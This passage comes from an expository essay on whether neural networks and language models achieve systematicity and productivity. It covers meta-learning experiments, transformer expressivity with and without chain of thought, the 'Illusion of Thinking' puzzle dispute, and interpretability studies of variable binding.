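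The network had a clear advantage on another task, in which 29 people guessed the outputs of seven instructions without seeing any examples. Most people used one disc per word and kept the discs in the order of the words. After training on some participants' guesses, the network predicted other participants' guesses much better than a symbolic program with these preferences built in. But the program could not learn further patterns from the guesses, so its lack of flexibility may have mattered more than its use of symbols.

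Goodale and Mascarenhas object that imitating human errors has nothing to do with the original challenge. An ability can be systematic even if people do not always use it systematically. For example, someone who has had a bad experience with a man named Bill may react differently to "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" than to the same sentence about other people. Systematicity is a property of the system that produces the behaviour, so a network that matches human behaviour, mistakes included, is not necessarily systematic.

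### New instructions and new functions

Goodale and Mascarenhas then tested whether the network at least behaves systematically. They chose the best of the networks trained only on correct outputs. They kept the test language and the 14 examples but generated 100 new instructions, and tried each instruction with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 instructions correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

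The network often failed on a slight variation of a phrase it had answered correctly in the original test, "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif". Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced the first "gazzer" with a word that the examples do combine with functions, as in "blicket zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif". The correct output is green green green pink green pink, but the network gave the equivalent answer under only 46% of the assignments. Shuffling the examples, as Lake suggested, raised this to 64%. Some of the wrong answers would be correct if "zup" applied to everything after it. Accepting those would raise the scores to 70% and 86%, but the remaining answers fit no way of grouping the words.

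Accuracy on this instruction also depended on the colour of the word that appeared only on its own. With the examples in their original order, the network was right 62% of the time when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. A process that applied the functions in the same way to every colour would not produce this difference.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also replaced "repeat three times" with other numbers. Training had covered functions that produce two to eight items, and the network could learn to repeat a disc between two and eight times, although its accuracy fell as the number rose. It could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or just once, which only requires returning the disc unchanged. When they trained new networks without any functions that produce four items, the networks could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, despite having practised with functions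 that produce fewer items and functions that produce more.

A learned limit on length explains the failure with nine discs. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, trained their own versions of the network and found that these had learned to stop after eight discs, the maximum in training. Even when given the first eight discs of a longer answer, the networks stopped there with a probability of at least 98%. This limit cannot explain the failures with one disc and four, which are stronger evidence against the idea that the network had learned what repetition is.

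Lake and Baroni's supplement reports that their best networks scored over 99% on 26 functions that had never occurred in training, which seems to contradict these failures. But each function produced eight items, a familiar length, and was tested only on single colour words. The network had to recognise a new arrangement of that length and put other colours into it. It could do that without being able to learn a function of an unfamiliar length.

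### Recombining familiar rules

The training languages cover most of what Lake and Baroni's validation set requires. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, compared the set's 200 languages with the training languages, ignoring the names of words and colours. In 179 of the 200, the same functions had already occurred together in training. A network could therefore score highly on this set by remembering combinations of functions and using the examples to work out which word goes with which function.

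The main network did worst on a language in which one word doubles a sequence and another triples it. The doubling word appeared in only one example, together with the tripling word, and the output was six discs. Other examples made the meaning of the tripling word clear, so one could infer that the other word doubles. The network often tripled instead, and only 41% of its answers in this language were correct.

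Woydt and colleagues distinguish errors that come from consistently applying a wrong assumption, for instance about how words group together, from errors that follow no consistent assumption. They argue that a systematic learner should not make the second kind. They think the network fails partly because it answers in a single attempt, without checking its guess about a function against the examples. They recommend training models to form, check and correct hypotheses about the rules, which they believe requires symbolic representations inside the network. Checking would have exposed the confusion between doubling and tripling, but this failure does not show that the checking has to use symbols.

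Willkomm and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, varied the instructions more widely. Their transformer scored 95.2% on new instructions from the validation languages, but most of these were short. As instructions grew from two words to eight, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%. Accuracy also varied among instructions of the same length. On seven-word instructions using the same function, which swaps two parts, it was 74–78% when one part was a single word and 36–51% when both were longer. The transformer could also apply each of two rules correctly but fail to apply one after the other.

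More examples sometimes made the results worse. A network trained with 15 examples per language scored 88% when tested with 25 examples and 41% when tested with 40. The additional examples provided more evidence, but they also made the input longer and less like the inputs in training. Doubling the width of the transformer added only about two percentage points.

The networks succeeded with new pairings of rule components they had practised. They failed when Willkomm and colleagues changed a single property of a rule to something absent from training, even if the examples demonstrated it equally often. Willkomm and colleagues call this "recombination, not rule abstraction". It is still an advance over the networks that could not combine "jump" with "twice", but these networks cannot learn every rule that the examples make clear.

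A successor to the method generalises over a similar range. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaced words with objects on a grid. In one puzzle, an object's shape makes it rotate, its colour makes it move right, and a particular neighbour makes it grow leftward. The network receives examples in which one or two of these conditions hold, and has to predict what happens when all three do. After practice on about 83,000 such puzzles, a network with 5.7 million weights did much better than o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025. The test puzzles combined transformations in ways new to the network, but it had practised all five basic transformations.

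### How a small network does it

None of these tests examines what happens inside the network. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, trained an even smaller transformer on a simpler version of the task, where it reached 98% accuracy, and traced how it arrives at its answers. Suppose that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and that the network has the example "A S D: pink red", in which S swaps two colours. To answer "B S A", it goes through these steps:

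1. It marks each colour with the position of its letter in the question. Blue gets "first" because B comes first, and red gets "third" because A comes third.
2. It marks each colour in the example's output with the position of its letter in the example's instruction. Pink gets "third" and red gets "first".
3. The output in the example begins with a colour marked "third", so the network produces the colour marked "third" in the question, which is red.
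4. The next colour in the example is marked "first", so the network produces blue.

The network matches positions regardless of which colours occupy them. This is an operation over variables in Marcus's sense. To check this explanation, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information for A and B at one point in the network. As they had predicted, the component that selects the next colour switched its attention from red to blue. The swap did not change the network's whole answer, because several components do the same job.

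A network can therefore learn a structure-sensitive process through practice, without a designer building it in. But the procedure Tang and colleagues describe applies only one function, and the larger networks performed worst when they had to combine several.

### Does practice explain systematicity?

Goodale and Mascarenhas would reject Lake and Baroni's claim even if the network had made no mistakes. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of why minds are systematic. Correct answers alone do not provide one, and Lake and Baroni give no reason why their training must produce systematic behaviour.

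Woydt and colleagues agree that one systematic network would not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, but they think a training method that reliably produced such networks would contradict the pair's main criticism. That seems right, because such a method would provide an account of how development leads to the right weights, which Chalmers said connectionists lacked. Lake and Baroni's method is not yet reliable enough. By their own account, not every training run succeeds, and even a top network's accuracy depends on irrelevant details such as colour.

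People aren't perfectly systematic either, so it may be unreasonable to expect perfect scores from a network. Nobody has tested people on Goodale and Mascarenhas's new instructions, and people might also get many of them wrong. Goodale and Mascarenhas admit this but strongly suspect that people would do better, and they think the method's supporters should test this. The instructions that the network never answered correctly may simply be hard. People are much less likely to do worse because a disc is yellow, or to be able to learn to repeat something three or five times but not four.

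Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a direct reply, but Lake has defended the general approach elsewhere. Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, argue that networks trained on symbolic tasks model human thinking better than purely symbolic systems do, because people use shortcuts. In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) argue that researchers have underestimated networks because ordinary training gives networks neither a reason to generalise systematically nor a chance to practise it. They accept that a network is unlikely to transfer a practised skill to very different problems, and that people usually have to design the practice.

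If practice is also the source of human systematicity, children should become more systematic with experience. Irie and Lake cite evidence that preschool children, but not infants, can work out the combined effect of two functions they have seen separately. This fits their view, but the ability could also mature with age, independently of practice. Lake and Baroni concede that no child learns from a long series of artificial grammars. They suggest that everyday life provides similar practice, because children keep encountering new words and have to combine them with familiar ones. Testing this would require a network that learns from the kind and amount of experience children have, and Irie and Lake know of no successful meta-learning model trained this way.

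## Can a network of fixed size be productive?

The networks trained on many small languages learned to stop after eight discs, the longest output in their training. Training on longer outputs would presumably raise this limit, but Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that every network must have such a limit, because a network cannot gain memory without becoming a different network.

### More tape for the same program

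Nested brackets illustrate their argument. "([])" is correctly nested and "([)]" is not, because a closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open. A Turing machine can check this by writing each opening bracket on its tape. At each closing bracket, it compares that bracket with the last one on the tape, then erases the one on the tape. The input is correctly nested if every comparison succeeds and the tape is empty at the end. The same program works for any depth of nesting, as long as there is enough tape.

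Now suppose that a network with ten units, each either on or off, reads the brackets one at a time. It has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and its state has to record which brackets are open and in what order. With two kinds of bracket, d open brackets can form 2^d different sequences, so the number of sequences with up to nine open brackets is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023.

The network needs one more state to mark inputs that already contain an error, so ten units are just enough for nine levels. A tenth level requires another unit, and someone has to connect it to the others and find weights for it.

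Fodor and Pylyshyn see a fundamental difference between adding memory to a Turing machine and adding units to a network. A Turing machine keeps its memory separate from its program, so we can add tape without changing how the machine computes. Adding units to a network changes its connections, which determine how it computes. They conclude that connectionist architectures "cannot, by their very nature, support an expandable memory" and therefore cannot be productive. Every real computer is finite too, so the argument depends on what happens when we add memory, not on whether the memory is infinite.

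Units with graded activations could avoid the problem only if their precision were unlimited. A single activation of 0.121 could stand for "([(", with 1 for a round bracket and 2 for a square one, but each further level requires another digit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that researchers widely regard unlimited precision as unrealistic.

### New sentences and deeper nesting

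Griffiths and colleagues distinguish the ability to produce something new from the ability to handle unboundedly many structures. Language models have had the first ability for years. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues found that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure that did not appear in its training data. Most of the new text followed the rules of syntax, so its novelty did not come mainly from errors like "the dog are barking".

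This kind of novelty doesn't require expandable memory. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 words, so even if only a tiny fraction are grammatical, a system limited to 20-word sentences will practically never run out of new ones.

Even a small network of fixed size could produce an unlimited number of sentences. It could keep extending "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", because it only has to keep track of its place in the current clause. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument applies only when a system has to keep track of more and more things at once, as it does with nested brackets. People are poor at this too, and most get lost after two nested clauses.

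### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The bracket network has to hold everything in one fixed set of units. A transformer uses the same weights at every position but has a separate set of activations for every token in its input, so its working memory grows with the text without adding weights. Real models do have a maximum input length, such as 256,000 tokens.

However, the number of layers is fixed. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a transformer performs the same number of sequential steps for ten tokens as for ten thousand. Computer scientists compare this with circuits of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which gives 1 if more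 than half of its inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey proofs that if a transformer answers in one pass and its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length, it can solve only problems in TC⁰.

This result does not rule out recognizing correctly nested brackets, a task that is in TC⁰. A simple method works for a single kind of bracket, and *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) connects it with one of its experiments. Attention can average over the text so far to compute what fraction of the brackets up to each position are opening ones. The input is correct if this fraction never falls below a half and is exactly a half at the end. For "())(", the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, so the transformer rejects it because the third is below a half. The method works at any depth without storing a list of open brackets.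 It fails with two kinds of bracket, because "([)]" passes the test for each kind but is wrongly nested.

Other problems are probably impossible in one pass. Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and we want to know where each cup ends up. The cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so a machine with a small, fixed memory can track any number of swaps by following them one after another. But standard conjectures imply that no circuit with a fixed number of layers can do this for every number of swaps. They also imply that no such circuit can work out, from any list of who told whom, whether a rumour could have travelled from John to Mary. A transformer has enough memory to track the cups but too few sequential steps, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn expected networks to run out of memory.

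### Writing steps down

A language model can perform more steps by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, which is called a chain of thought. Each new token takes another pass through the network, and that pass can use everything written so far. For example, the model could follow the cups by writing down the new arrangement after every swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculated how much this adds. The table combines their results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey. In the table, n is the length of the input.

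| Number of written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can compute, and possibly more |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly what a Turing machine can compute in a number of steps up to a fixed power of n |
| Unlimited | Anything that a Turing machine can compute |

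The proofs have to deal with the fact that a model can only add to the end of its text, whereas a Turing machine can go back and overwrite its tape. The model therefore writes a log of what the Turing machine does and works out from it what would be on the tape. Suppose that the machine starts on square 0 and the log reads:

1. Write a, move right.
2. Write b, move right.
3. Write c, move left.

Adding up the moves gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the machine is now on square 1. It was last there at step 2, when it wrote b, so it now reads b. Attention can both add up the moves and find the earlier step.

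Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses a simplified form of attention, but Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof for the standard form. Both proofs need precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, partly because a longer text has more positions for the network to distinguish. This growth is very slow, since the logarithm of a trillion is only twice that of a million. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) restricts weights and activations to three values, but the network then needs more layers and units as the maximum number of steps increases. So none of these proofs uses a network whose size and precision are both strictly fixed.

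Another practical difficulty is that a log of every step eventually exceeds the model's maximum input length. In *PENCIL* (2025), the model regularly replaces its written steps with a summary of the current state and continues from there. The text needs to be only as long as what the computation must remember, however many steps it takes. *PENCIL* includes a proof that a transformer of fixed size can simulate the steps, recognise when a summary is due and write it.

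### Is the text a tape?

The text a model writes is an expandable memory by Fodor and Pylyshyn's own test, because adding to it doesn't change the weights, which play the part of the program. If pencil and paper can reveal what a person is capable of, as they believe, written steps can presumably do the same for a model.

But the text is made of symbols, so a defender of the classical view could say that the network alone is not productive in the strong sense, and that the network and its text together are a symbol system. The model also reads back its activations from earlier positions, which are not symbols, but this doesn't weaken the argument much, because the weights compute these activations from the tokens. We could delete them all after every step and recompute them from the text, so everything the model carries forward is in the text.

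It is hard not to concede that much to the classical side, but symbols are only one way to store intermediate results. A network could also gain steps by feeding its activations back in without turning them into tokens, although choosing a token has the advantage of discarding small errors in the activations. The symbols in the text also do not settle how the network carries out each step. A model that reads "John loves Mary" and writes "Mary is loved by John" may or may not have symbols inside it.

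Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory is also about what goes on in the head, and people understand most sentences without writing anything down. These sentences never nest very deeply, so a single pass through the network may be enough.

### Inputs longer than those in training

Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether Chomsky's ranking of languages by the kind of machine they require predicts which networks can generalise to longer inputs. Kolaitis and Sengupta think circuits are a better guide to transformers, because transformers work in parallel with a fixed number of layers. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories, including several based on circuits, with experimental results, and no theory predicted all the results.

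In their tests of length, they trained small transformers on inputs of 8 to 32 items and tested them on inputs of up to 256. They trained each of 27 designs five times. With one kind of bracket and no limit on depth, only one of the 135 trained networks succeeded at every length. Its design gave it no explicit information about positions, which the counting method doesn't need. With two kinds of bracket, none succeeded.

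Altabaa and colleagues trained and tested transformers on inputs of the same length. The transformers could handle four levels of nesting at every length up to 256, but without a limit on depth they succeeded only up to length 64. Fixed-size networks can therefore learn nesting as deep as people can manage, but they rarely learn a rule that works at any depth.

Writing out the steps can make longer problems learnable. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a transformer trained only on problems requiring at most four steps. It generalised to more complex problems in tests of up to 11 steps.

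Written reasoning also makes a large difference to language models. Altabaa and colleagues tested five models without it, and with inputs of 128 items these models could reliably do only the simplest tasks, such as checking whether a list contains a particular connection. With written reasoning, GPT-5, a model from 2025, solved most of the tasks at that length. Nested brackets were an exception. Altabaa and colleagues think the model probably failed there because the test required it to list every symbol that could come next at every position.

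### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) started a controversy over whether written steps make models productive in practice. The paper used four puzzles to test models trained to write long chains of thought. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution is recursive: the solver moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, two rows of n checkers change places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The other two puzzles are ferrying pairs of people across a river and restacking blocks.

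Shojaee and colleagues tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles of different sizes. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write less, although most were well below their output limits. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving abilities.

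Critics objected that some of the puzzles demanded too much output. A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than two tokens per move. In a preliminary test reported in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), models asked for a program that prints this solution usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they could state the recursive rule in full, although another machine has to carry it out. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) added that some of the puzzles had no solution.

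Shojaee and colleagues then removed river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that the collapse begins with much smaller puzzles. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255, and most models failed to take three pairs across the river, which needs only 11 moves. The objections therefore invalidate some of the hardest puzzles but do not explain the failures on smaller ones.

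### Noise or a missing rule?

A model's success rate can collapse suddenly as a puzzle gets longer, even if its error rate per move stays the same. If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with 12, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

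Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent errors do not fit the data well. They propose that small errors in attention accumulate over the text until they push the model towards a wrong token. In a simple case, their formula becomes

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task and r is the amount of noise. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100% at length 20, 63% at length 100 and 6% at length 400. The general formula has two adjustable numbers. It closely matched the accuracy of three models from 2025 on many tasks, although it failed completely in one case.

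In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and reported similar collapses on nine puzzles. They argue that a model following a real algorithm would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop suggests the model is using rules of thumb. This argument is weak, because a small constant error rate also produces an abrupt drop, as their own analysis of the Tower of Hanoi shows. Developers have since released stronger models, so the puzzle sizes at which these six failed are not a guide to current limits.

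If the errors are random, repetition should remove them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Their system makes a fresh request for every move and gives the model only the information it needs for that step. It repeats the request until one answer is k votes ahead of any other. If each answer is correct with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the winning answer is correct with probability

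pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If p = 0.99, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all the moves, and requiring a lead of four gives about a 99% chance. An ordinary program counts the votes and passes the disks' positions from one request to the next, so this system relies even more on symbols outside the network than a chain of thought does.

Voting doesn't help when a model keeps making the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the strategy for Checker Jumping and measured how often they got each move wrong. Errors were very rare on most moves, but in large puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. The difficult moves differed from model to model, so the puzzle alone does not explain them. Asking for eight moves at a time and comparing overlapping predictions let o4-mini solve puzzles with 13 checkers on each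 side, whereas asking for one move at a time and voting had failed beyond 11.

Accumulated noise does not explain why a model repeatedly fails at the same few positions, though it may explain many failures on long tasks. A process that applied the strategy purely by its form would treat those positions like all the others. These models were given the strategy as a general rule but did not apply it uniformly.

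## What happens inside language models when they handle relations?

The models that kept failing on a few moves of Checker Jumping had the strategy in their prompt, but we cannot tell from their answers alone whether they applied it unreliably or did something else entirely. Correct answers can be just as hard to interpret. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes behavioural systematicity, which is a pattern in a system's answers, from representational systematicity, which is a property of the internal states that produce them. Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion was about representations, but most tests of networks measure only behaviour.

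To show behavioural systematicity, a researcher needs test items that a network can get right only by being systematic. This requires knowing what the network was trained on, which outsiders rarely know for large language models. To show representational systematicity, the researcher must find internal states that stand for the parts of a structure and show that the network uses the same states when the parts change places.

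Vegner and colleagues give examples of how behaviour can mislead. Some animals can match a pair of identical shapes to another pair of identical shapes, which seems to require a concept of sameness, but later experiments found that certain animals were responding to how varied the items in a display were. A transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan predicted the next turn extremely well, but it had learned a street map with impossible roads. When researchers forced it to make a detour, it found far fewer valid routes.

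Failing a test also doesn't show that a network lacks the relevant representations. In another experiment, a transformer's activations contained the variables it needed for a new kind of problem, but it did not use them and got the answers wrong. Vegner and colleagues think a network would meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge if it passed a valid test without having systematic representations.

### Reading a state and changing it

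Researchers can look for a representation by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about that property, but the network may never use it. Probes can even detect properties that are irrelevant to the network's task or vary at random in the data.

Causal intervention is a stricter test. A researcher runs the network on two inputs and saves its internal states, then reruns the first input with one state replaced by the corresponding state from the second run. The researcher predicts how the answer should change, based on a hypothesis about what the state represents. If the answer changes as predicted, and other replacements don't change it, there is good evidence that the network uses the state as hypothesized.

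### Variables in an ABA pattern

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on Llama3-70B, a language model with publicly available weights. The task used the same ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus had tested with infants. The model saw two complete examples and an incomplete third, such as

dog cat dog, sun key sun, pen cup …

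and had to continue with "pen". It answered 95% of such problems correctly, although the words were arbitrary.

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions independently of one another. Yang and colleagues found three types of head that matter for this task:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the words within an example. At the second "dog", they attend to the first "dog" and pass on where the match is, which marks the word as an instance of variable A. In "dog cat cat", the match is in second place, so the last word is an instance of B.
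2. Symbolic induction heads, in intermediate layers, complete the pattern of variables. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the last words of the earlier examples. Both are instances of A, so these heads predict another A.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that A stands for in the unfinished example, which is "pen".

To test the first two steps, Yang and colleagues paired prompts in which the same word stands for different variables. The partner of the prompt above would be

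cat dog dog, key sun sun, cup pen …

This prompt follows the ABB pattern, and its correct continuation is also "pen". Suppose we copy a head's output from the second prompt into the first. If the output represents the word "dog" or the answer "pen", nothing should change. If it represents the variable, the model should apply ABB to "pen cup" and answer "cup", which is wrong for both original prompts. The researchers measured

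effect = (cup − pen) after the change − (cup − pen) before it,

where "cup" and "pen" stand for the scores the model gives these words as continuations. If the scores were 3 and 8 before the change and 6 and 4 after it, the effect would be 2 − (−5) = 7.

Copying the outputs of the first two types of head had the predicted effect. To identify the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues kept the pattern the same and swapped the two words in the unfinished example. They then disabled heads one after another, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead disabled heads from the same layers that had small effects, they had to disable nearly all of them to lower the probability as much.

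The model therefore has a process that responds to form, since the same heads handle arbitrary words according to which ones match. However, its variables are not completely abstract. The outputs of the first two types of head mainly reflect which variable they represent, but they also retain some information about the particular word. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model probably carries out only "an approximate version" of the three steps. They tested the effect of copying on 20 prompts that the model had already answered correctly, and the only relation was sameness.

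### Where the variables come from

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on the same two patterns, ABA and ABB, to find out when such variables develop. They calculated the average difference between a network's internal states for the two patterns and used it to switch the state from one pattern to the other. When a network first reached 95% accuracy, they measured its flip rate, the share of prompts on which it gave the other pattern's answer after the switch.

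| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 different tokens, two patterns | 0% |
| 100 different tokens, two patterns | 5% |
| 100 different tokens, ten patterns | 95% |
| 500 or more different tokens, two patterns | Close to 100% |

In another experiment, half of the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. The networks still solved almost every problem that kept this split, but the flip rate was close to zero, compared with 98% when any token could play either role. Networks can thus perform equally well with different representations. When Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles, the networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but those with larger vocabularies succeeded.

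Attention was unnecessary. A simple network without it reached a flip rate of 100% in all five training runs, though it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer. Unlike Llama3-70B, the small transformers had no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. They developed symbol abstraction heads, then applied the pattern by rotating the vectors for the two words so that the correct one ended up where the output layer reads it.

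A high flip rate is weaker evidence for symbols than it may seem. With two patterns, the network needs only one internal switch between repeating the first word and repeating the second. The switch is independent of which words are used, as a variable should be, but it need not belong to a larger representation with parts.

### Tags that tie items together

An ABA pattern only requires the model to detect which words match. The binding problem arises when a text mentions several people and several facts about them. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA-30b short texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in.

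They propose that the model gives Alice and France one tag and Bob and Thailand another. It adds the tag to its representation of each item:

state for an item = vector for the item + vector for its tag.

To answer the question, the model looks for the country with the same tag as Bob. Feng and Steinhardt call the tags binding IDs. They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 texts. Adding this difference to the state for France and subtracting it from the state for Thailand should swap the countries' tags, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often the answers still matched the original text, after correcting for the model's general preference for certain answers.

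| Change to the internal states | Questions about Alice | Questions about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Change the countries' states by a random vector of the same size | 98% | 100% |

Swapping both sets of tags is the most convincing test. Either swap alone ruins the answers, but together they cancel out, as they should if only the match between tags matters.

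The tags also carry over between tasks. With three people and three countries, the model answered 88% of questions correctly using tag differences estimated from the same task, and 80% using differences from a task about fruit. Guessing would give 33%. But differences from a task with longer descriptions gave only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which binding works differently.

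The model can attach a tag to any name or country, so a tag works much like a variable. But tags are not discrete. Mixtures of tags often work as tags too, and the model confuses tags that are too close together. A program that compared arbitrary labels would not behave this way, but we would expect this behavior from Smolensky's overlapping roles.

Vegner and colleagues point out that the experiment also does not test whether the model can exchange the two items in a relation, because Alice can live in France but France cannot live in Alice. A shared tag groups John with Mary without determining who loves whom. Feng and Steinhardt estimate separate tag vectors for people and for countries, which suggests how a model might also mark roles, but they did not test this.

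### Three ways to find the right item

Later researchers concluded that the tags represent order, with one tag for the first group of items, another for the second, and so on. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes how Llama-3-70B uses order tags to bind a character, an object and the object's state. When asked about the state, the model follows a pointer back to it.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that order explains the answers well only when the list is short. They used pairs of texts like the two in this table, which list what four people love and end with a question about one of them.

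| Place in the list | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

Researchers copied the model's internal state at the end of the second text into its processing of the first, at the point where it is about to retrieve its answer. The new answer depends on what that state represents.

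| What the copied state represents | Answer to the first text |
|---|---|
| The second group in the list | Jam |
| The name "Ann" | Ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing relevant | Tea |

In lists of 20 groups, position controlled the answer for groups at the beginning and end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The model compensated by using the name or the pointer. It needs the pointer because attention only reaches earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", the model can store information about Tim at the word "tea", but not information about tea at the word "Tim".

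Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula that adds up the three influences, representing them as a broad peak around the right position and sharp peaks for the name and the pointer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its predictions for a model with 2 billion weights scored 0.95. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every answer as equally likely. The researchers found the same mixture in nine models with up to 72 billion weights.

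Looking up a name is close to what a symbolic program would do. But such a program would find "Pete loves pie" equally well anywhere in the list, while these models mix methods differently for sentences of the same form, depending on their position in the list.

### Following a chain of assignments

In programming, a variable can take its value from another variable. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights to follow such chains. For example, a program might contain the lines

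k = 2, j = k, b = j, w = j

and then ask for the value of w. The model has to go from w to j, from j to k and from k to 2, ignoring b. The actual programs had 17 lines and required one to four steps.

The model learned in three phases. It first learned only that the answer is a number, and was right about 12% of the time. It then began to favour numbers from the first two lines, where long chains often start, and reached 56% accuracy. Finally, it learned to follow the chains and answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

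To trace how the model does this, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain, here the 2, and copied individual internal states from the model's run on the changed program into its run on the original. If a copied state carried the number towards the answer, the model should output the new number. In most programs, the number moved along the chain from line to line through successive layers. One attention head handled both the second and the third step, which suggests that the model reuses an operation instead of learning each step separately.

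The researchers also looked for separate representations of names and numbers. A classifier selected 10 components of the model's states that predicted the number and 26 that predicted the variable's name. Swapping only these components between programs changed the output as predicted 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names, which confirmed that the model uses the components the classifier found.

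Of these mechanisms, this one is the most like a conventional symbol system, because it has names, values and a reusable operation for getting from a name to its value. But the model kept its early shortcut. When the answer is on the first line, the model often moves the number straight to the end of the program without passing it along the chain. The new programs also resembled the training programs and had chains of the same lengths, so the high score does not show that the model could follow a chain of ten steps.

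### Structure that researchers build or look for

Smolensky and colleagues started with a symbolic procedure and asked whether a transformer could carry it out. Their paper *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes how a transformer could learn a task from examples in its prompt by operating on tensor products. McCoy and colleagues note that this is a theoretical demonstration of what transformers can do. It rules out the claim that the architecture is unsuited to symbol processing, but trained models may work differently.

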